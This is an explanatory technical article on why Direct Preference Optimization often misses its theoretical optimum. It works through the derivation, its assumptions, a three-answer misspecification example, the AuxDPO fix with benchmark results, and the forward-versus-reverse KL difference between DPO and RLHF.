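# Why Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) often misses its theoretical optimum

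## What DPO promises and what the promise assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. Both methods start from a model that can already follow instructions and shift it towards answers that people prefer, while keeping it close to the original model. DPO replaces RLHF's separate scoring model and reinforcement learning loop with a classification loss.

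The case for DPO rests on a theorem. Under certain conditions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is exactly the model that RLHF would produce if every step worked perfectly. In practice, trained models often miss this optimum. Each way of missing it traces back to a condition that the derivation uses, so it helps to go through the derivation slowly.

### Preference data and two-stage RLHF

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows a model's initial text prediction phase into three kinds: instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF and DPO are methods of preference fine-tuning, which deals largely with style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, so the data consist of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, and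 marks one as preferred (y_w, for "win") and the other as dispreferred (y_l, for "lose"). One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written answers and a label for the one the human preferred.

In DPO, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref.

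To get from comparisons to something a computer can maximise, both methods borrow a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r(x,y), a single number, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

```
P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) ),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring the first. The chance is about 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the reward gap is the log-odds log(p/(1−p)). Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

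Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

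```
average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and swapping them can change its value. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

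### From reward to loss

The derivation of DPO starts from that second-stage objective, with any reward function r. Fix a prompt, write out the KL divergence as an average, and divide through by −β. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

```
average over y from π of [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]
```

The trick is to fold the reward into the denominator of the logarithm. Define a new distribution

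```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence is left to work on, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the target policy: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

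This much was already in the literature, and it is not directly usable, because Z(x) runs over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

```
r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the chance that a rater prefers y1 to y2 depends on nothing except the two policies. What remains is to put the policy in training, π, where π* stood, and to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

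```
margin   = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
DPO loss = average over comparisons of [ −log σ( β · margin ) ]
```

DPO replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is called the implicit reward. Each gradient step pushes towards a higher log-probability for the preferred answer and a lower one for the dispreferred answer, with a weight that shrinks as the implicit rewards come to rank the pair correctly. DPO requires neither a reward model nor sampling from the policy.

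Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero, then every reward function equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the target policy, so writing the reward as a log-ratio of policies loses no generality. In this sense, fitting a policy with DPO is fitting a reward model, and the fitted policy is already optimal for that reward without further training.

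### The guarantee for a single comparison

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, put the guarantee in a form that mentions neither the reward nor the normaliser. Take two answers a and b, and let p be the true share of raters who prefer a. At the optimum,

```
π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) × ( p/(1−p) )^(1/β)
```

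In words, the target odds are the reference odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The formula follows in one line from the derivation: the log-odds of the preference equal β times the margin, so the margin must be log(p/(1−p))/β. (DPO's logistic loss is not the only one with this minimiser; Kim and colleagues prove the same for a whole family of losses built on Bregman divergences.)

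The exponent has a large effect on the shifts the formula requires. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation, which require the following shifts.

| Share p preferring a | Raters' odds | Shift at β = 0.5 | Shift at β = 0.1 | Final odds at β = 0.1, starting from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | 0.58 |
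| 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 | 590 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion | 35 million |

The row for p = 0.6 represents a mild preference for a. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours a by 58 to 1. The target policy therefore sharpens the raters' 60/40 split into near certainty rather than reproducing it.

Now suppose the reference policy starts at odds of 1 to 100 against a. The perfect optimum multiplies these odds by 58, to about 0.58, so the answer that most raters prefer is still the less likely of the two. At β = 0.5, the odds rise only from 0.01 to 0.0225. Starting odds this lopsided are not unusual. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so for two answers of 100 tokens each, a disadvantage of 4.5% per token is enough to produce such odds.

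Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the target policy ranks a pair correctly only if the reference log-odds exceed the negative of the reward gap divided by β. In the example, the reference odds must be better than 1 to 58. They also conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives wherever this condition fails, which seems to overreach. The DPO derivation requires the odds to rise by the right factor relative to the reference policy, but not to exceed one. Given the true preference shares, both methods arrive at odds of 0.58, so both rank the pair incorrectly. Ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, can therefore fall short of 100% without any fault in the training.

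### What has to hold

The derivation used five assumptions, some of them openly and some in passing.

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out even some preferences with a consistent order. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C. Log-odds add up under Bradley–Terry, so the odds for A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a share of 69%. If the raters actually split 60/40 on that pair too, they still rank the answers A, B, C, but no assignment of rewards reproduces all three shares. A cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, violates the model more obviously. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the exact requirement: for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. They also show that a larger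 network cannot repair a violation, because DPO predicts preferences only through differences between scores. Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same weakness, so this assumption does little to explain why the two methods would give different results.

The p in the formula is the true share of raters who prefer an answer, which most preference data don't include. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have two answers per prompt and a single label. The observed share is then 1, whatever the real split. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so the margin at the exact minimum is infinite too, as Wills and colleagues' characterisation of the minimiser also implies. An infinite margin divided by any β is still infinite, so β drops out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the exact minimiser on such data does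 not depend on the reference policy. The penalty for drifting from that policy, which was the reason for including β, therefore has no effect on where the minimum lies.

The comparisons must also cover the possible answers. Kim and colleagues' proof assumes data on every pair of answers, while Yang and colleagues assume only that a chain of comparisons connects any two answers to a prompt. If raters compare A with B and C with D, and nothing links the two pairs, the loss determines the odds within each pair but not the odds of A against C. With one comparison per prompt, it determines a single ratio but not how much probability goes to everything else the model could write.

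The derivation also makes an assumption about the policy class, the set of all policies that the model can represent by changing its parameters. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution for "a general non-parametric policy class", which means that π may be any distribution. The step from "KL(π ‖ π*) is smallest at zero" to "the solution is π*" depends on this. If π* lies outside the class, the minimum is above zero and the closed-form solution describes a policy the model cannot represent. Hu and colleagues count the architecture, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), early stopping and even the precision of the arithmetic as restrictions on the class, so some restriction is always present.

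The last assumption is that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. In practice, training takes a limited number of noisy gradient steps from the reference policy.

These last assumptions cause a problem when each pair has only one label. An exact minimiser on such data would be useless, because its margins would be infinite and it would not depend on the reference policy. DPO still often works well in practice, which Hu and colleagues attribute to early stopping and similar restraints that keep the policy away from this degenerate minimum. But the derivation does not hold under those restraints, so DPO's practical success is weak evidence that trained models reach the theorem's optimum.

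### Capacity, optimisation and data

Kim and colleagues write that in practice DPO often misses its optimum "because of limited model capacity and imperfect optimization". A third cause is the data, which their theorem takes as given. Yang and colleagues assign each of the three its own error term. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies.

The data gap is the difference between the optimum for the true preference shares and the optimum for the available labels. More labels shrink the error in the estimated shares, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The exponent 1/β then magnifies the remaining error. If 100 raters judge a pair whose true share is 0.6, an estimate of 0.55 or 0.65 would be ordinary, since each is about one standard error away. At β = 0.1, the odds should shift by a factor of 58, but an estimate of 0.55 implies a factor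 of about 7 and an estimate of 0.65 implies nearly 490.

The optimisation gap is the difference between the policy in the class with the lowest loss and the policy that training returns. The loss can be a poor guide to the size of this gap. In the example with p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the average loss on the pair starts at 0.693, when policy and reference agree, and reaches its minimum of 0.673 when the policy has shifted the odds by a factor of 58. At a factor of 10, the loss is already 0.677. The loss curve would therefore look almost converged while the odds were still off by a factor of almost six.

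The capacity gap is the difference between the target policy and the best policy that the model can represent. Yang and colleagues expect it to be small for networks with very many parameters, and Wills and colleagues prove that, for one standard type of network, adding capacity can make this part of the error arbitrarily small. Hu and colleagues would reply that the relevant class contains only the policies that training can reach under its constraints, which are far fewer than the architecture could express. On that reading, early stopping can be counted under the capacity gap as well as the optimisation gap, and the boundary between the two is partly a matter of convention.

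Hu and colleagues tested the effect of a restriction in a case small enough to have no other complications. They took three answers with known preference shares that fit the Bradley–Terry model, and trained one policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward and another on the DPO loss. Without any restriction, the two policies practically coincided, as the theorem requires. When they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives, the policies ended up further apart as the penalty grew stronger. The two objectives share a target but measure distance from it differently, so their best policies differ once the penalty puts that target out of reach.

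## Three answers and one parameter: how a limited model reverses a preference

Hu and colleagues' test left open how much harm a restricted policy class can do. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a case in which DPO leaves the model with a lower expected reward than it had before training and makes the best answer the least likely one. This happens because the problem is misspecified, meaning that the true reward lies outside the set of rewards that the policy class can express.

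### DPO as a weighted projection

Take one pair of answers. Let p be the true share of raters who prefer the first answer, and q the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict. With unlimited labels, the average DPO loss on this pair is

```
−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q)  =  H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)
```

H(p) measures how divided the raters are, and no change to the policy affects it. KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the divergence, and summing over all pairs gives Gopalan and colleagues' first result:

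```
DPO's implicit reward = the r in R that minimises  Σ n(a,b) · KL( p_true(a,b) ‖ p_r(a,b) )
```

Here R is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, n(a,b) is the number of times raters compared a with b, and p_r is the share that the reward r predicts. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto R. It picks the closest reward in R, and pairs that raters compared more often count more toward the distance.

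If the true reward is in R, every divergence can be zero at once and the counts make no difference. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note this independence for some objectives when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but warn that it is fragile because real preferences may not follow that model. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can fail even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, if the policy class is too small. This is like fitting a straight line to points on a curve, where no line fits everywhere and the best line therefore depends on where most of the points are.

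Gopalan and colleagues regard this as normal for language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 answers of just three tokens, each with its own reward, whereas a model like Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters.

### The example

There is one prompt with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Answer 2 is the best and answer 3 the worst. The model has a single parameter θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

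```
( e^θ, e^−θ, 1 )
```

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each answer starts with probability one third and the expected reward is 2. A positive θ favours answer 1 and a negative θ favours answer 2. The probability of answer 3 is always the geometric mean of the other two, so it always lies between them. The model therefore cannot produce the correct order (2, then 1, then 3), even though the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Wills and colleagues analyse preferences that do not follow it exactly, and they describe the two lines of work as complementary.

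With β = 1, the difference in implicit reward between two answers is the difference between their exponents.

| Pair | True reward gap | Share of raters preferring the first | Gap the model can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 1 | 0.731 | −2θ |
| 2 over 3 | 2 | 0.881 | −θ |
| 1 over 3 | 1 | 0.731 | θ |

The first two pairs call for a negative θ and the last for a positive one. Suppose raters compare answers 1 and 3 k times for every comparison of each other pair. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

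```
2·[σ(2θ) − 0.269] + [σ(θ) − 0.119] + k·[σ(θ) − 0.731] = 0
```

Each bracket is a predicted share minus a true share, and the 2 in front appears because the gap between answers 1 and 2 changes twice as fast as θ. (The numbers 0.269 and 0.119 are the shares preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 3 to answer 2.)

With equal counts (k = 1), the solution is θ ≈ −0.43. With k = 10, it is θ ≈ +0.40. Setting θ = 0 reduces the left side of the equation to 0.462 + 0.381 − 0.231k, which is zero at k ≈ 3.65, so the solution changes sign there. Above that ratio, DPO moves the model towards answer 1.

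| Policy (β = 1) | θ | Probabilities of answers 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, k = 10 | +0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same class | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 |
| Unrestricted target policy | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 2.58 |

The expected reward is 2 + (e^−θ − 1)/(e^θ + e^−θ + 1), so any positive θ brings it below the starting value. Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example numerically, with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons and then with 10 of each, and reported the same two values of θ.

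The limited model and the comparison counts together cause this failure, and neither of the other two gaps from the previous section contributes. The equation uses the true shares, as if there were infinitely many labels, so collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change it. The loss is convex in θ, so it has one minimum, which the calculation finds exactly. Coverage is also complete, because the reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third and raters compare all three pairs.

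The outcome is also more extreme than likelihood displacement, where the preferred answer may lose probability but still gains relative to the dispreferred one. Here the probability of answer 2 falls from 0.33 to 0.21, while that of answer 1, which most raters like less, rises to 0.47.

### Why RLHF does not make the same mistake

RLHF with the true reward can't end below the starting reward in any policy class that contains the reference policy. At θ = 0 the KL penalty is zero, so the objective equals the reference policy's expected reward. The best policy in the class must score at least as high after its KL penalty is subtracted. In the example, this policy gives answer 2 nearly the highest probability the class allows, which is about the same as under the target policy, and only swaps the other two answers.

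DPO has no such floor because it is trained to predict the labels in the dataset. Wills and colleagues measure success at this with contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer relative to the reference. When k = 10, any policy with a positive θ scores 64% on this measure, and any policy with a negative θ scores 36%. Ten of every twelve comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and only a positive θ gets that pair right, so the positive θ that DPO finds makes the better predictor. RLHF instead weights answers by how often the policy writes them, and once the reward is known, the number of times raters compared them has no effect.

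(This comparison gives RLHF a perfect reward model. The general contest between the two methods, including cases where the reward model is the weaker part, is a separate matter.)

Changing the loss does not help much. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that pulls each margin towards a fixed value. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO that discourages the preferred answer from losing probability. In Gopalan and colleagues' run with k = 10, both reached θ = 0.10, moving less far than DPO but in the same wrong direction. For IPO, the direction reverses at the same ratio as for DPO, 3.65, because the two losses have proportional gradients with respect to θ at the reference policy.

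The reversal comes from having only one parameter, not from the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that with a uniform reference policy and no restriction on the policy class, IPO ranks answers correctly for all Bradley–Terry preferences, whatever distribution the compared answers come from. An unrestricted IPO policy trained on the example's comparisons would rank the answers 2, 1, 3.

### How contrived are the counts?

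The failure occurs only if answers 1 and 3 are compared at least 3.65 times as often as the other pairs. If the two answers in each comparison came from the uniform reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the model. Gopalan and colleagues assume in their general setup that the answers come from the reference policy, so the failing case departs from that setup. Their projection result doesn't depend on this assumption because it takes the counts as given.

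Unequal counts can arise naturally if the answers come from another source. The ratio of 10 corresponds to drawing pairs independently from a source that produces answer 2 once in 21 attempts and each of the others ten times in 21. At the threshold, the source produces answer 2 about 12% of the time. So the example describes data from a source that seldom produces the best answer, which is plausible when a team reuses an existing preference dataset.

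Comparisons drawn from the reference policy behave better because they make DPO match RLHF when reward gaps are small. With small gaps, the divergence between two coin flips is roughly proportional to the squared error in the predicted gap. If both answers also come independently from the reference policy, the projection becomes an ordinary least-squares fit under that policy, and its solution is the same small step RLHF would take at a large β. In the example with equal counts, shrinking all the rewards by a factor of 100 brings both methods to θ ≈ −0.005. At the original reward scale, the logistic curve flattens and the two methods give different values of θ, though with the same sign.

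Balanced counts can therefore also lower the reward. If the reference policy starts at θ = 2, where answer 1 has a probability of 87% and answer 2 only 1.6%, equal counts lower the expected reward from 1.90 to 1.87. Drawing the pairs from that reference policy would give about seven comparisons of answers 1 and 3 for each comparison of answers 1 and 2, and DPO would then raise the reward to 1.93. In both cases, matching the comparisons to the reference policy helps.

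A practitioner can't easily check which side of the threshold a dataset is on, because the figure of 3.65 comes from the true rewards, which are unknown in practice. Gopalan concludes in a talk on the same work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, that there is in general no way to predict whether training will turn out well or badly. That seems right for the kind of mismatch in the example, though drawing comparisons from the reference policy removes one source of that mismatch.

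Gopalan and colleagues' wider theory is a local approximation that describes small movements around the reference policy and becomes accurate as β grows. The reversal does not depend on this approximation. In this model the log-ratios are linear in θ, so the DPO loss depends only on the product βθ, and a smaller β just makes θ larger. At β = 0.1 and k = 10, θ is about +4.0 and the model writes answer 1 in 98% of cases. A model of the same class trained with RLHF would write answer 2 almost every time. The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, however, does rely on the local theory.

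### AuxDPO

If the true reward lies outside R, one option is to give the fitted reward extra freedom without giving the policy more parameters. The difficulty is doing this so that the resulting policy still matches the one RLHF would produce.

For a large β, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the expected reward by a straight line in the parameters and the KL penalty by a quadratic. Maximising the difference gives

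```
θ_RLHF ≈ θ_ref + (1/β) · F⁺ · g(r)
```

The vector g(r) is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference policy, and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when each parameter changes. A step of this form is called a natural policy gradient step. The reward affects the step only through g(r), so two rewards with the same gradient lead to the same policy, at least locally. The differences between such rewards form the null space, which is the set of reward changes that don't move the RLHF solution.

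AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ to each answer's implicit reward, confines these variables to the null space, and minimises the DPO loss over θ and δ together. The policy still depends only on θ, so the auxiliary variables can be discarded after training.

In the example the null space is easy to find. Raising θ increases the probability of answer 1 and lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount, to first order. A bonus added equally to the rewards of both answers therefore has no effect on the gradient. So AuxDPO may add any number c to answers 1 and 2 together. The fitted rewards become θ + c, −θ + c and 0, and the true ones, shifted so that answer 3 has zero, are 1, 2 and 0. Solving the two equations gives

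```
θ = −0.5,   c = 1.5
```

This fits all three reward gaps exactly, so every divergence in the projection is zero and the counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues obtain θ = −0.50 for both the balanced and the unbalanced data. The expected reward is 2.20, which is higher than DPO's in both cases.

It is still well short of the 2.42 that RLHF reaches in the same class, because β = 1 is not large. Under the local theory, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) are equivalent because they differ only by the bonus of 1.5 on the first two answers. At β = 1, exact RLHF gives θ ≈ −1.0 for the first and −0.5 for the second. As β grows, both solutions shrink towards zero and the relative difference between them disappears. Accordingly, Gopalan and colleagues' guarantee for AuxDPO holds only for sufficiently large β, far above DPO's original default of 0.1.

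### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They used two benchmarks: RewardBench v2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and dispreferred answers, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam-style questions, for which they paired the correct option with an incorrect one. In the in-domain setting, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the remaining 20%. In the out-of-domain setting, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset.

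The main measure is ranking accuracy, reported as a percentage change relative to the model before training. A 50% rise could mean that accuracy went from 40% to 60%.

| Model | Benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Out-of-domain: DPO | Out-of-domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench v2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
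| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench v2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench v2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, but it did not always beat the other methods. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.2 1B gained 14.6% from out-of-domain training with IPO and 12.5% with AuxDPO.

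Gopalan and colleagues also checked Llama 3.1 8B's generated answers on MMLU-Pro. The figures here are plain accuracies. The model scored 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After in-domain training, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. With UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects they report separately. In history, for instance, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

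### Was misspecification the cause?

These gains are sizeable but weak evidence that AuxDPO works by correcting misspecification. None of the benchmarks has a known true reward, so nobody can tell how far that reward lies outside R or whether AuxDPO brought the policy closer to the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues did not train an RLHF policy on the same data for comparison.

IPO and DPOP have no mechanism for dealing with misspecification, and both failed in the three-answer example. Yet with UltraFeedback they brought Llama 3.1 8B to 31.7% and 32.6% on generated answers, roughly 5 points above DPO. AuxDPO beat DPO by 12 points, so a good part of that lead could come from another weakness of DPO or from DPO's settings in this experiment.

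A more serious problem arises with real models, for which Gopalan and colleagues estimate the null space from the training data, using two auxiliary variables per comparison. The constraint then requires the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its auxiliary variable, to sum to zero. Each gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, about 8 billion for the largest model, and they note that there are far fewer training comparisons. So few vectors in so many dimensions are usually linearly independent. If these are, the sum is zero only when every auxiliary variable is zero, and AuxDPO turns back into DPO.

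By the same reasoning, ordinary DPO is not misspecified on the training pairs, at least locally. When the gradients are independent, a small change to the parameters can produce any combination of small margins on those pairs. The argument that rewards vastly outnumber parameters applies to all possible answers, but the loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Hu and colleagues define the policy class more narrowly, as the policies that training can reach. This would leave more room for misspecification, but AuxDPO's constraint does not describe that class.

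In practice the auxiliary variables did not vanish, because the implementation for large models replaces the strict constraint with a penalty computed on each batch. It also adds a term that keeps the variables away from zero, which Gopalan and colleagues say they included to avoid the trivial solution. Each training answer therefore has an adjustable offset that can absorb part of the loss, reducing how much the policy has to change. That could reduce overfitting or soften the effect of wrong labels, whether or not the policy class is too small. The experiments don't include a run with the same offsets and no null-space penalty, which would help separate these explanations.

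The best evidence for the intended explanation comes from runs in which Gopalan and colleagues limited the trainable parameters. They unfroze between 25% and 100% of the layers, or trained only the last layer or a small adapter inside it, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO at the lowest capacities, as the theory predicts, since a smaller policy class can represent less of the true reward. But the theory also predicts that the advantage will shrink as capacity grows, and every figure in the table above comes from training all the parameters. The advantage was smallest for the 8B model in three of the four combinations of benchmark and setting, which fits the prediction loosely, though the models differ in more than size.

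## Covering every peak or choosing one: two approximations to the same target

The three-answer example went wrong because raters compared one pair far more often than the others. A restricted policy class can also lead DPO and RLHF to different policies, even when the comparisons are perfectly balanced. Both methods then only approximate the target policy, and they use different criteria for the best approximation.

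### Why any restriction matters

Hu and colleagues put the point as a theorem. Let S be the set of policies that training can produce, and give both methods the same true preferences. Then it can happen that

```
the policy in S with the lowest RLHF loss  ≠  the policy in S with the lowest DPO loss
```

Early stopping and weight decay restrict S even if the network is large. One epoch at a fixed learning rate reaches only policies within a limited number of gradient steps of the reference policy, and weight decay in practice rules out policies that need large parameters. (Early stopping fits the theorem loosely, since it leaves each method partway along its own path and not at the best policy in a shared set.)

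The proof uses a very small case. Each prompt has two answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and β = 1. The target policy then gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. Write p for that share and π for the probability that the trained policy gives the first answer. Up to constants,

```
RLHF loss = KL(π ‖ p)        DPO loss = KL(p ‖ π)
```

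If π can equal p on every prompt, both losses are lowest when it does. The minima can differ when the model has to use the same π for several prompts. If 90% of raters prefer the first answer on one prompt and 50% on another, DPO's loss is lowest at π = 0.70, the average of the two shares. RLHF averages the log-odds instead, which gives odds of √(9 × 1) = 3, so its loss is lowest at π = 0.75. With shares of 99% and 50%, the minima are at 0.745 for DPO and 0.91 for RLHF.

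The two methods can have the same minimiser. With a single prompt and a permitted range for π that excludes p, both pick the end of the range nearest to p. Yang and colleagues also prove that the minimisers differ, but their proof assumes that a larger margin always lowers the loss, which is true only if the labels all agree. Hu and colleagues' proof uses the true shares.

### Which answers the divergence averages over

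KL(π ‖ π*), the policy-to-target divergence, averages log(π/π*) over answers sampled from the policy. It is large if the policy often generates answers that the target policy almost never would, but omitting a good answer raises it only slightly. KL(π* ‖ π), the target-to-policy divergence, averages log(π*/π) over answers sampled from the target policy. Omitting a good answer raises this divergence a lot, while bad answers raise it only by taking probability away from good ones. Most papers call the first "reverse KL" and the second "forward KL", but *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) swaps the names.

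*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects each method with one direction of the KL divergence. For RLHF, the direction follows from the derivation of DPO, which rewrites maximising the objective as minimising KL(π ‖ π*). This equivalence holds for every policy, so even if the policy class excludes π*, the optimum for RLHF is still the policy in the class with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

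For DPO, Ji and colleagues analyse a generalised loss. They draw K answers from the reference policy, score each with a reward model, and compare two sets of weights:

```
label weight of answer i   =  exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)
policy weight of answer i  =  w_i / Σ_j w_j,   where w_i = π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)
loss  =  − Σ_i (label weight i) · log(policy weight i)
```

As K grows, both denominators become predictable. The average of π/π_ref over draws from π_ref is 1, so the sum of the w's approaches K. The average of exp(r/β) is Z(x), so the other sum approaches K·Z(x). The label weight therefore approaches π*(y_i|x)/(K·π_ref(y_i|x)). Averaging over draws from π_ref cancels the π_ref in that denominator and leaves

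```
− Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π(y|x)  +  constant   =   KL(π* ‖ π)  +  constant
```

This result requires an unlimited number of answers per prompt, all drawn from the reference policy, and graded labels from the same reward that defines the target. Ordinary preference data have two answers and often a single label. For such data, the projection result from the previous section is the exact statement, and it sums a separate target-to-policy divergence for each pair. Hu and colleagues' case avoids this problem because a single pair contains every possible answer.

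It also matters where β is applied. Ji and colleagues split it into a factor β_π that multiplies the policy's log-ratio and a factor β_r that divides the reward. The formulas above apply β only to the reward, whereas ordinary DPO applies it only to the policy. With DPO's choice, the theorem compares softened distributions, in which every shift away from the reference odds is raised to the power β. At β = 0.1, a 1,000-fold shift in the odds becomes a twofold shift. The softened distributions match if and only if the original ones do, but the restricted model that is closest by one measure may not be closest by the other.

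### Two good answers and a bad compromise

Suppose an answer contains two words that British and American writers spell differently. Raters are happy with either convention but dislike a mixture. The target policy writes British, mixed and American answers with probabilities (0.48, 0.04, 0.48). The model chooses each spelling independently and picks the American one with probability q, so it can express only

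```
( (1−q)²,  2q(1−q),  q² )
```

The target-to-policy divergence is smallest when the model's average number of American spellings matches the target's, which is one word in two, so q = 1/2. Setting the derivative of the policy-to-target divergence to zero gives log(q/(1−q)) = −(1−2q)·log 24, which has three solutions. The divergence is smallest at q = 0.056 and q = 0.944, and has a local maximum at q = 1/2.

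| Policy | q | British, mixed, American | Target-to-policy KL | Policy-to-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest target-to-policy KL | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Lowest policy-to-target KL | 0.056 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.003 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

The first policy covers both peaks, but half of its answers are mixtures that the target almost never produces. The second produces a mixture 11% of the time but almost never produces one of the two good answers. Which answer it loses is random, because a policy that favors the other one scores equally well.

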